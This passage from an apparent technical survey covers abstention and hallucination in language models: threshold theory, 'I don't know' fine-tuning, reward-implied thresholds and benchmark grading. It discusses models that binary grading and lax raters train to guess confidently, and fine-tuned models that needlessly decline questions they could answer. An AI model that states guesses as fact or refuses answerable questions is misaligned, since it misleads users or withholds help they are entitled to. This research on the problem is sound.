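where α and β are positive constants set by the developer and A is the lowest expected loss that the predictor can reach on that input. The best r is zero when αA = βc. To match Chow's rule, this has to happen exactly when the top label has a probability of t.

With ten labels and λ = 3, t = 0.75 and c = 0.25. If the top label has a probability of 0.75 and one other label has the remaining 0.25, A is about 0.87, and β/α must be about 3.5. If the other nine labels share the 0.25 equally, A is about 4.6, and β/α must be about 18.4. No single value of β/α is right for both cases. A ratio of 18.4 would make the system answer every question that has only two plausible labels, even when they are equally likely. A ratio of 3.5 would make it abstain on questions where the other nine labels are equally likely, unless the top label had a probability of at least about 0.98.

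Ni and colleagues left open whether any loss for a separate rejector could be consistent with more than two labels. Mao and colleagues answered yes in 2023, proving that the predictor's lowest expected loss must depend only on the top label's probability and identifying three losses that meet this condition. One is the mean absolute error, 1 − p(y). Its lowest expected value is 1 − q, where q is the top label's probability, and the predictor reaches it by putting all its probability on that label. With A = 1 − q and α = β, the best r is zero when 1 − q = c, or equivalently q = t.

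The solution has practical drawbacks. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mean absolute error is hard to optimise. Their bound for it also grows with the number of labels n. For small ε, an excess surrogate loss of ε guarantees only that the excess true cost is at most 2n√ε. When ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.2 for ten labels but 20 for a thousand, which guarantees nothing because the cost can't exceed 1.

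They also give a simpler method with two stages. First, train the predictor with ordinary cross-entropy and freeze it. Then train the rejector on

1{predictor is wrong} · log(1 + exp(r)) + c · log(1 + exp(−r)).

If the frozen predictor is right with probability q on some input, the expected loss is lowest at r = log(c/(1 − q)). This is positive exactly when q > t, so the rejector follows Chow's rule for that predictor, however poor the predictor is. In experiments on three image datasets, the two-stage method consistently had a lower abstention loss than methods that train with an extra "abstain" label. Training the predictor and rejector together did about as well as those methods.

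### Thresholding estimated probabilities

The oldest approach is to train a classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and abstain when its top probability is below t. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so its minimum is at the true probabilities, p(y) = q_y. Setting t to zero in the derivation for the "abstain" label gives the same result. For a classifier that reaches this minimum, this abstention rule is Chow's rule.

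In *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) worked out which convex losses are consistent when there are two labels. Ni and colleagues proved consistency for a range of smooth losses with any number of labels, and in their experiments, cross-entropy with a threshold outperformed training a separate rejector.

The threshold can be set on a classifier's score instead of on the probability. When a two-label classifier is trained with the logistic loss, the sign of its score gives the label. Ni and colleagues' formula for the cut-off on the score's size simplifies to log λ, or about 1.1 when λ is 3. If a developer later decides that errors are worse and raises λ to 9, they only have to move the cut-off to about 2.2. Bartlett and Wegkamp's hinge loss, by contrast, has the weighting of errors against abstentions built in, so changing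 that weighting requires a new training run. The same is true of the hinge losses for more than two labels that Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) proved consistent in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*.

This approach needs good probability estimates, which neural networks often don't give. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* avoids estimating probabilities by training one yes-or-no classifier per label to detect whether that label's probability is above t. The training penalty is t for a wrong "yes" and 1 − t for a wrong "no". For a label with probability q_y, the expected penalty is t(1 − q_y) for "yes" and (1 − t)q_y for "no", so "yes" is better exactly when q_y > t. The system abstains if every classifier outputs "no". When t is at least one half, at most one label can have a probability above t, so at most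 one optimal classifier outputs "yes".

This method works with any loss that is consistent for ordinary two-label classification, including some that can't estimate probabilities. In the paper's experiments, such losses could help when some training labels were wrong. The method is less flexible, though, because the classifiers indicate only which side of one particular t each label falls on.

### What the theorems assume, and what fails for generated text

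These results are about classifiers. They assume that:

- each training example has a correct label and comes from the same distribution as the inputs in later use;
- the set of possible labels is fixed;
- the developer knows the cost of abstaining relative to an error;
- training comes close to the minimum of the expected loss, not just of the loss on the training examples;
- the family of models is rich enough to contain the optimal policy, or nearly so.

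The assumption of a fixed set of labels fails most clearly. A language model can name the author of *Pride and Prejudice* as "Jane Austen", "Austen" or "It was Jane Austen", among other wordings. Suppose a developer treats each whole reply as a label, uses the loss with an "abstain" label at λ = 3, and has training data in which four wordings of the answer are equally common. When the loss is minimised, each wording has a probability of 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14, and "I don't know" has about 0.43. "I don't know" is then the most likely reply, even though the model gives no probability to any other author. Grouping replies by meaning would solve this, but the loss treats each wording as a separate label.

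A classifier also outputs its highest-scoring label, while a language model writes its reply one token at a time, often sampling each token according to its probability. A model that sampled from the distribution at this minimum would abstain 43% of the time on every question, however easy.

Always choosing the most likely next piece doesn't restore the rule either. Suppose an event happened in 1912 or 1913, with equal probability, and the model writes "19" before the last two digits. The model assigns each year a probability of 0.29, less than the 0.43 for "I don't know", so it should abstain. But "19" has a combined probability of 0.57 as the first piece, so the model writes it and then gives a year that has only a 50% chance of being right, below the required t of 0.75.

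The assumption of correct labels holds for factual questions with an answer key, but not for requests such as "Explain the causes of the First World War", where a reply can be partly right and graders may disagree. The assumption of a known cost is also hard to meet, because a chat log rarely shows how much harm a wrong answer would do. Cao and colleagues extend their result to costs that vary with the input, but the developer still has to know the cost for each training example.

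Minimising the training loss closely is a problem because large models can memorise their training data. Suppose every training question appears with one correct answer and the model memorises them all. Then q is effectively 1 on those questions, so at λ = 3 the answer gets a probability of 1/1.75, or 0.57, and is always more probable than "I don't know". The model has minimised the training loss without ever making abstention the more probable response, and whether it abstains on new questions depends on how it generalises. Cao and colleagues bound the difference between training loss and expected loss for suitable bounded losses, and the bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. But it also grows with the complexity of the model family, so it guarantees little for a model with billions of parameters and a few thousand fine-tuning questions.

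The assumption of a rich family is the hardest one to apply to language models. A clear factual question has one correct answer, so some function of the question answers every such question correctly. That function is Bayes-optimal and never needs to abstain on these questions. Real models need to abstain because their knowledge is limited, so their family doesn't contain this function. Plain Bayes-consistency is therefore a guarantee about a function these models can't represent. H-consistency bounds still apply if their conditions on the family H hold, but the minimisability gap may be large.

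One way around this is to define q relative to the model's own information, as in the previous section. The input x is then, for example, the model's internal activations and its proposed answer, rather than the question alone. The two-stage method fits this definition well. The language model is the frozen predictor, a sample of its outputs are marked right or wrong by people or against an answer key, and the rejector learns a yes-or-no decision that needs no fixed list of answers. Mao mentions a 2024 application of learning with a fixed predictor to decontextualisation (rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense on its own). But the rejector is a separate component, so training it doesn't teach the language model itself to say "I don't know".

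Most recent extensions of the theory, including *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), concern systems with several experts. Language models often serve as the motivation more than the test case. Mao's 2025 thesis, for example, opens with hallucinations, but its abstention experiments use images. An exception, listed in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), is a framework for allocating queries in extractive question answering with language models, where the answer is a stretch of text copied from a supplied passage. A passage contains finitely many stretches, so the possible answers are known in advance, which they aren't when a chatbot writes freely.

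## Supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples

Unlike a separate rejector, supervised fine-tuning can teach the language model itself to say "I don't know". The usual recipe, which dates from late 2023, has four steps:

1. Ask the model a large set of questions that come with an answer key, and record one or more of its answers to each.
2. Grade the answers against the key.
3. Choose a target reply for each question: a correct answer if the model succeeded, "I don't know" if it failed.
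4. Fine-tune the model on these targets with cross-entropy.

Versions differ mainly in the third step. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) grades one answer per question. In its main version, the target is always the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to each of about 87,600 trivia questions from TriviaQA and counts a question as known only if all ten are right.

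Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) also take ten samples in *Alignment for Honesty* and compare several ways of using them. One method counts a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. Another turns every sample into its own training example, so a question with six right answers and four wrong ones gives six examples whose target is an answer and four whose target is "I don't know".

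### The threshold that this loss produces

Suppose that, given everything the model can tell about a question, its best guess is right with probability q. If the targets come from single graded answers, the target is the guess with probability q and "I don't know" with probability 1 − q. The expected loss is

−q log p(guess) − (1 − q) log p("I don't know").

As with the "abstain" label in the previous section, each probability at the minimum of the loss is proportional to its weight. The weights here add up to 1, so "I don't know" gets a probability of 1 − q. Under greedy decoding, where the model gives its most likely reply, it answers when q is above one half. The loss doesn't include the penalty for an error, so this threshold stays the same however serious a mistake is. It matches Chow's rule only when the penalty λ is 1.

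When λ = 3 and q = 0.6, the model assigns probability 0.6 to its guess and 0.4 to "I don't know", so it answers even though answering has an expected score of −0.6.

The remedy is to multiply the loss on every "I don't know" example by λ, or equivalently to include λ copies of it. The weights become q and λ(1 − q), which gives

p("I don't know") = λ(1 − q)/(q + λ(1 − q)).

The probability of "I don't know" exceeds that of the guess exactly when q < λ/(1 + λ), which is the threshold t. At q = 0.6, the guess has weight 0.6 and "I don't know" has weight 1.2, so "I don't know" has a probability of two thirds and the model abstains. At q = 0.8, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the model answers. The optimum of the weighted recipe is therefore Chow's rule, but only for the λ that the developer chose before training. *R-Tuning* uses the unweighted loss, as do Cheng and colleagues.

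### Cut-offs, wordings and sampling

A cut-off over several samples also moves the threshold. If each of ten samples is independently right with probability q, all ten are right with probability q¹⁰, which is above one half only when q is above 0.93. At least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is above one half when q is above 0.07. Requiring all ten to be right therefore corresponds to a very different penalty from requiring at least one.

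| Training data | Greedy model answers when q exceeds | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| One target per graded answer | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same, with "I don't know" weighted by 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Known if at least one of ten is right | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Known if all ten are right | 0.93 | 14 |

A cut-off only works this way if the model's uncertainty shows up as disagreement between samples. Suppose that for each question in a group of obscure questions, the model gives the same guess every time, and 60% of these guesses are right. Each question then has ten right answers or ten wrong ones, so 60% of the group counts as known under any cut-off. If the model can't tell which questions it gets right, it answers all of them. Weighting by λ still works because it doesn't rely on disagreement.

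Wording also shifts the threshold, as it did with the "abstain" label, because Cheng and colleagues use only one sentence for "I don't know". If the answer has k equally common wordings that begin with different tokens, each has a probability of q/k, and the most likely reply is an answer only if q/k > 1 − q, or q > k/(1 + k). Three wordings therefore have the same effect as λ = 3, and if the developer also weights "I don't know" by 3, the combined effect is that of λ = 9. The number of wordings is unrelated to the penalty for an error, yet it makes the model more cautious on questions that invite a full sentence than on questions with a one-word answer. A fixed answer format would prevent this.

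If the model samples its reply instead of giving the most likely one, it has no threshold. At q = 0.6 and λ = 3, the unweighted model answers 60% of the time, for an expected score of −0.36 per question, while the weighted model answers a third of the time and scores −0.2. At q = 0.8, always answering would score 0.2, but the weighted model answers only 57% of the time and scores 0.11.

### Marking the answer as "sure" or "unsure"

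The tag in *R-Tuning* avoids several of these problems. After the model answers, the developer adds a fixed question about whether it is sure and reads the probabilities of "sure" and "unsure". If the labels come from single graded answers, unweighted cross-entropy has its minimum at p("sure") = q. Both tags have a fixed wording, so the probability isn't split across different phrasings. A system can then show the answer whenever p("sure") exceeds t, for any t, without retraining. If it just picks the more likely tag, the threshold is again one half.

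Every training example puts the tag after a correct answer, even when the tag is "unsure". This is a weakness because the model can learn which questions are hard but never sees "unsure" after a wrong answer. A variant that needs no grading samples ten answers to each question and assigns "unsure" to the half of the questions with the most disagreement. The probability of "sure" may then still rank the answers, but it no longer estimates q.

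Zhang, Diao and colleagues measured how well the combined probabilities of the answer and the tag rank right answers above wrong ones, using average precision (100 is a perfect ranking). With LLaMA-13B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, ordinary fine-tuning reached 51.9 and *R-Tuning* 68.9. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the scores were nearly equal, at 94.0 for ordinary fine-tuning and 94.4 for *R-Tuning*. On ParaRel topics left out of training, the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and only 74.6 with *R-Tuning*.

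### A dedicated token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add a new token, [IDK], to the model's vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text, with no question set or answer key. When the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, part of the target moves from the correct token to [IDK]. The share that moves is

u = ½ × (1 − p(correct token)/p(top token)).

If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the target probability u for [IDK] is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the correct token. When the correct token is already the most likely, u is zero and an extra term in the loss lowers the probability of [IDK].

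The factor of one half acts much like λ. Suppose the top token is right with probability q and the rest is spread thinly over many other tokens. The average target is then q for the top token and about (1 − q)/2 for [IDK]. Ignoring the extra term, [IDK] becomes the most likely token when q is below a third, as it would under Chow's rule with λ = ½. Cohen and colleagues chose the factor for stability, not to match a cost. Without the cap and the extra term, the model learned to put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere. Even with both, training failed on their two smallest models.

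With Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, selective risk fell from 48% to 27.5%, and the model still answered 52% of all questions correctly. On PopQA, which has more obscure questions, selective risk fell from 64.5% to 21.9%, but the share of questions answered correctly also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%. Cohen and colleagues achieved much of this reduction in risk without training, by sampling several answers from the original model and abstaining unless more than half had the same meaning. Selective risk was then 31.5% on TriviaQA and 31.3% on PopQA, with almost the same shares of questions answered correctly.

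### How many correct answers the models lose

Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat on 11,313 TriviaQA questions left out of training. They also trained it on labels made from the answers of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions.

| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Abstains, known | Abstains, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
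| The model itself | 28.6 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 46.2 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 3.3 | 27.7 | 50.7 |
| Baichuan | 8.9 | 1.7 | 36.4 | 53.1 |

About 45% of the questions counted as known, so the model trained on its own labels abstained on more than two fifths of all questions. That much abstention would be reasonable if the remaining answers were very reliable, but 17% of them were wrong. A model that followed Chow's rule at the threshold of 0.93 implied by these labels would get at most 7% of its answers wrong. Errors in the automatic grading, which agrees with people about 90% of the time, may explain some of this difference. The rest suggests that the model was poor at telling which questions it could answer, because a badly placed threshold alone would make it either abstain too often or answer too often, not both.

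With Baichuan's labels, coverage fell from 35% to 11%, but selective risk fell only from 17% to 16%. Part of the drop in coverage comes from the larger share of "I don't know" examples in those labels. *KARL* (2026) points out that developers have to collect new labels for each model because the labels transfer poorly.

Yang and colleagues' results fit the thresholds derived above. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. When one right answer in ten was enough for a question to count as known, the model declined 10% of the test questions it had answered correctly before fine-tuning, and 48% of those it had failed before and still couldn't answer correctly. When each sampled answer became a separate training example, which should give a higher threshold, these figures rose to 16% and 68%. On questions from a different source, this second model declined 24% of those it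 had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

These results don't show whether the training beats a simple threshold on the original model. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three question sets, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. It withheld the original models' answers with the highest semantic entropy, a measure of how widely several sampled answers differ in meaning, until coverage matched that of *R-Tuning*. Selective risk averaged 29.0% for *R-Tuning* and 23.6% for the original models, and *R-Tuning* was worse in all nine combinations of model and question set. The original models therefore contained information about their own errors that the fine-tuned ones didn't use. Semantic entropy needs extra samples for every question, but a small classifier on the model's activations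 averaged 24.8% without them.

### Mixed labels near the boundary

An and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the labels. A model can get a question right by luck or wrong because of its formatting, and the label then doesn't reflect the model's knowledge. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to predict whether it would answer correctly. The classifier did only slightly better than chance on the questions closest to its boundary. They then fine-tuned the model on the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary. The training target was the correct answer if the classifier predicted that the model would answer correctly, and "I don't know" otherwise.

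With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this approach scored 77.6 on a combined measure of answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones. Training on a middle band scored 74.6, and training on the nearest quarter scored 73.2. The standard recipe without filtering scored 75.0. A simpler filter, which keeps a question only if ten sampled answers are all right or all wrong, scored 76.2.

These gains are modest, and the filter also removes mixed labels that reflect real uncertainty. If q is 0.6, then 40% of the targets should be "I don't know", and the loss encodes q through that mixture. Under the unanimous filter, a question with q = 0.6 survives only 0.6% of the time, and 98% of the survivors have an answer as their target. The threshold is still one half, but it becomes very hard to move. Answer and "I don't know" targets now have weights of q¹⁰ and (1 − q)¹⁰, so weighting "I don't know" by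 3 raises the threshold only to 0.53. Raising it to 0.75 would take a weight of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A developer who wants the threshold to reflect the harm of wrong answers would do better to remove grading errors and keep the questions on which the model is really uncertain.

The combined measure can also hide how much a comparison depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. When the model received documents containing the answer, one version of An and colleagues' method got 55.8% of questions right and 9.2% wrong. A baseline that used the classifier's labels without dropping any questions got 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong. The filtered version scores higher on the combined measure, 69.3 to 61.0. But with λ = 3 the two tie at about 28 points per hundred questions, and with λ = 1 the baseline leads by 54 to 47.

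An and colleagues also varied the share of training examples whose target was an answer. As this share increased, both correct answers and errors rose. The researchers conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't remove errors and needless abstentions at the same time.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Ordinary instruction tuning has the opposite problem, because its target replies come from people or other models and may contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts, collected its most likely answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt, and called a fact unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with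 different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, it did worse on other questions, and the relationship was close to linear:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned).

If half of the training facts are unknown to a model before fine-tuning, it should answer about 40.6% of test questions correctly after learning only the known half, and about 36.4% after learning all of them. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of this drop in accuracy. *R-Tuning* includes the correct answers to questions the model got wrong in its training targets, so it also trains on unknown facts, but for only one pass through the data.

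Imitation may explain why fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples can work. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the targets of its unfamiliar training examples. The model makes confident statements if those targets were confident statements, and it should abstain if they were "I don't know".

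Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) test this directly with longer replies in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the target replies in a set of chatbot conversations into single claims and checked which ones the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall. They built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 examples of declining, varying only the share of known claims in the other 1,777 replies. They then asked each model for 500 short biographies.

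| Known claims in training replies | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 39% |

All three models were trained on equally many examples of declining, but only the one whose other training replies stayed within its knowledge declined often. Adding "I don't know" examples to an instruction-tuning set may therefore achieve little if the rest of the set teaches the model to state facts it doesn't have. Caution again meant fewer supported claims. The model trained only on known claims gave 2,679 in total, against 4,268 for the one trained on an even mix. A closely related model from the same study declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly creative-writing tasks where there was little to get wrong.

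Imitation doesn't explain all of the errors, though. Becker and colleagues report that Kaplan and colleagues (2026) attribute the errors to forgetting, as new facts interfere with those the model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues' results support this. When they trained PaLM 2-S only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had always got right before this training was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. A habit of guessing can't explain that drop, because the model had known these answers.

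Gekhman and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on facts it always got right answered 40.5% of the test questions correctly, while one fine-tuned on facts it sometimes got right answered 43.6%. Questions near the boundary, which An and colleagues remove to sharpen abstention, may thus be among the most useful for teaching a model to answer.

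## What human preferences and right-or-wrong grading teach about guessing

The threshold for answering comes from the mix of target replies in supervised fine-tuning and from the rewards in preference training and reinforcement learning, where a developer can set it unintentionally.

### The threshold implied by a reward

Let R₊ be the average reward for a correct answer, R₋ the average reward for a wrong one and R₀ the average reward for abstaining. An answer that is right with probability q earns qR₊ + (1 − q)R₋ on average. As long as R₊ is larger than R₋, answering is better than abstaining exactly when

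q > (R₀ − R₋)/(R₊ − R₋).

With rewards of 1, −3 and 0, the right-hand side is 3/4, the threshold already derived for λ = 3. The formula also applies to rewards that nobody designed as a scoring rule, such as average human ratings.

Human raters miss errors. Suppose they notice a share d of the wrong answers and rate the rest as correct. A wrong answer then earns −3d + (1 − d) = 1 − 4d on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/(4d).

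| Errors that raters catch | Average reward for a wrong answer | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3 | 0.75 |
| 80% | −2.2 | 0.69 |
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | below 0: always answer |

If raters catch a fraction d of wrong answers and reward the rest as correct, a penalty meant to set the confidence threshold at t actually sets it at 1 − (1 − t)/d. The model should therefore always answer once d is 1 − t or less. A developer who knew d could compensate with a larger penalty. For example, if raters catch half the errors, a penalty of 7 brings the average reward for a wrong answer back to −3.

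However, no single penalty works if d varies, and it probably does, because errors about obscure subjects are harder to spot. If raters catch 90% of the errors on popular subjects and 20% on obscure ones, the implied threshold is 0.72 for popular subjects, but the model should always answer on obscure ones, so it would guess most often on the subjects it knows least about.

Raters can also reject correct answers, which makes the model more cautious. If they catch half the errors but also mark a tenth of the correct answers as wrong, the average reward is 0.6 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625. Raters who dislike abstentions make the model less cautious. If they catch every error but give "I don't know" an average reward of −1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

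WildBench is a benchmark in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3–4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5–6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. OpenAI points out that "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a made-up answer. If abstaining earns 3.5 points and a wrong answer 5.5, the midpoints of those ranges, the implied confidence threshold for answering is negative as long as a correct answer earns more than 5.5, so a model trained on such grades should never abstain.

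### Comparing pairs of replies

RLHF usually gets its rewards from a model trained on raters' choices between two replies. This reward model's loss is lowest when the difference between two replies' scores equals the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. The difference therefore measures how consistently raters prefer one reply, which need not match how much harm the less preferred reply would do.

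Suppose every training pair compares an answer with an abstention. Raters prefer a correct answer to an abstention 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) and prefer an abstention to a wrong answer 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1). The score for a correct answer is then log 19 ≈ 2.94 above the score for abstaining, and the score for a wrong answer is log 4 ≈ 1.39 below it. The implied threshold is 1.39/(1.39 + 2.94) ≈ 0.32, so these preferences reward the model for answering even when it is twice as likely to be wrong as right.

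For a threshold of 0.75, the lower gap would have to be three times the upper one, so raters would have to prefer abstention to a wrong answer by odds of 19³, or 6,859 to 1. Hardly any group of raters agrees that often, even about a dangerous mistake. Missed errors lower the implied threshold. If raters always prefer the abstention when they notice an error, but notice only half the errors and otherwise prefer the answer 95% of the time, they choose the abstention in 52.5% of these pairs, which implies a threshold of about 0.03.

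These calculations assume that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as the raters can. If it can't distinguish them at all, it gives both the same score, and the best policy doesn't depend on q. The language model should always answer if that score is higher than the score for abstaining, and always abstain if it is lower. A developer who wants a particular threshold therefore needs to set the rewards for the three outcomes directly, as RLVR allows, and have a check that catches errors reliably.

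### Why guessing beats abstaining under right-or-wrong grading

Many automatic checks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the implied threshold is 0. Guessing is then a dominant strategy because it never scores lower than abstaining and sometimes scores higher.

OpenAI's result is that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, for a test-taker who knows that the grading is binary but not which answers are correct. Some reply other than an abstention earns the point, and there are finitely many plausible replies. Whatever the test-taker believes, at least one of these replies must have a positive probability of being correct, so its expected score is above zero, while an abstention scores zero. Someone who has no idea of a stranger's birthday should still name a date, for an expected score of about 1/365.

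This is still true when the model can use a search engine. Searching raises q on many questions, but when it finds nothing useful, a guess is still worth more than "I don't know".

Graders that sometimes accept wrong answers strengthen the incentive to guess. OpenAI notes that language models used as judges sometimes mark long incorrect replies as correct, even in mathematics. If a judge passes 10% of wrong answers, even a guess with no chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

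In reinforcement learning with this reward, an abstention can never have a positive advantage. Suppose GRPO samples eight replies to a hard question. Four abstain, and the other four are guesses that each have an independent 10% chance of being right. In 66% of such groups every guess is wrong, so all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing. In the other 34%, at least one guess is right. Training then makes the right guesses more likely and makes the abstentions and wrong guesses less likely, with the same negative advantage for both. The average reward is 0.1 for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so over many groups probability moves from abstaining to guessing.

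India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance tests have penalised wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. On a question with four options, a penalty of 1/3 of the marks for a correct answer gives a blind guess an expected score of zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the test-taker can rule out an option or has another reason to favour one.

### How common benchmarks grade "I don't know"

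OpenAI argues that evaluations cause hallucinations indirectly, by influencing what developers aim for. If the scores people use to compare models reward guessing, a developer who trains a model to abstain will see it fall in the rankings. To find out how common such scoring is, OpenAI examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

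Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the mathematics sets Omni-MATH and MATH, and IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows its formatting instructions. SWE-bench, also among the nine, gives a faulty patch the same score as an admission of uncertainty. On the tenth, WildBench, abstaining can earn some points, but perhaps fewer than an answer with errors would.

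This is a small sample chosen for its influence, and abstaining makes little sense for some of the tasks, such as writing a summary without commas. HELM's much larger collection also contains tests where the right answer is to express uncertainty. One question in its bias tests describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that the information given isn't enough to tell.

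Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but OpenAI argues that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though its user gets only false answers. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error.

For the same reason, OpenAI doubts that adding more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. The argument applies to a developer who cares only about those scores, but real developers have other goals. For example, OpenAI released the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA.

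### What post-training does to calibration

Right-or-wrong rewards also affect the probabilities a model gives its answers. Suppose a pretrained model has well-calibrated probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the four options of a question. If it samples its answer from these, it is right with probability 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. If it always picks the first option, it is right with probability 0.6. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model puts all its probability on that option, even though the option has a 40% chance of being wrong.

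GPT-4 is an early example of calibration worsening after pretraining. Plots from 2023, reprinted by OpenAI, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes this to later training stages replacing cross-entropy, which favours calibrated probabilities, with other objectives.

Losing this kind of calibration isn't always a fault. OpenAI describes a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the sense used for pretrained models, because its replies don't follow the distribution of the training text. Training a model to abstain more often than abstentions occur in its training text also moves it away from that distribution.

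The harmful changes are those that destroy information about which answers are wrong. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared published versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. Moon gave both versions of each model 500 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in four orders, and measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy.

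Overconfidence rose in all four models, by 0.093 on average (95% interval 0.084 to 0.101), while accuracy barely changed. For example, a model that had been right on 60% of questions with an average confidence of 65% would still be right on 60%, but its average confidence would be about 74%.

Most of the rise looks like sharpening, where large probabilities grow and small ones shrink but their order stays the same. For example, squaring the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. The top answer is the same, but its raw probability now passes a threshold of 0.75. Temperature scaling reverses sharpening by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Here a temperature T of 2 restores the original numbers.

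Moon fitted one temperature per version and found that it was higher after preference training in every model. After scaling, the calibration error of the two versions differed by at most 0.015. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one also changed little, by at most 0.016 after scaling. The models had therefore kept nearly all of their information about their own errors, and a developer could recover usable probabilities by fitting a single number on labelled questions.

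Earlier work partly fits this picture. Moon cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted one temperature. But other studies Moon cites found that confident errors grew across Tulu 3's training stages, and that later training can make confidence either more or less useful. Moon's four models are also less independent than they seem. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 have almost the same post-training recipe, and the preference data come from only two sources.

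A model can become more overconfident on multiple-choice questions without getting worse at deciding when to answer. When Moon's prompts for short-answer questions stated a penalty for wrong answers, all four models scored higher after preference training than after supervised training. With λ = 3, though, every version still scored lower than always abstaining would have.

With no scoring rule in the prompt, the finished versions of the four models abstained on only 1% to 12% of 500 short factual questions. When Moon told the models never to abstain, versions from all the training stages were right on only 35% to 61% of questions. At λ = 1, a model that answered everything and was right 35% of the time would lose 30 points per hundred questions. Training had thus left the models close to answering every question, which is the policy that right-or-wrong grading favours. Moon's comparison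 can't establish which stage was responsible, or whether pretraining alone would have had the same result.

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) also covers Tulu 3's training stages, but its questions have no answer. Any specific answer therefore has q = 0, and under Chow's rule the model should abstain at every positive penalty. The benchmark can test whether a model recognises unanswerable questions, but it can't distinguish a threshold of 0.1 from one of 0.9. Measuring the threshold requires answerable questions on which the model is unsure.

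### Frontier models under a fixed penalty

A public test now penalises the largest models for errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, consists of factual questions from fields including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining scores 0. In the notation used here, λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

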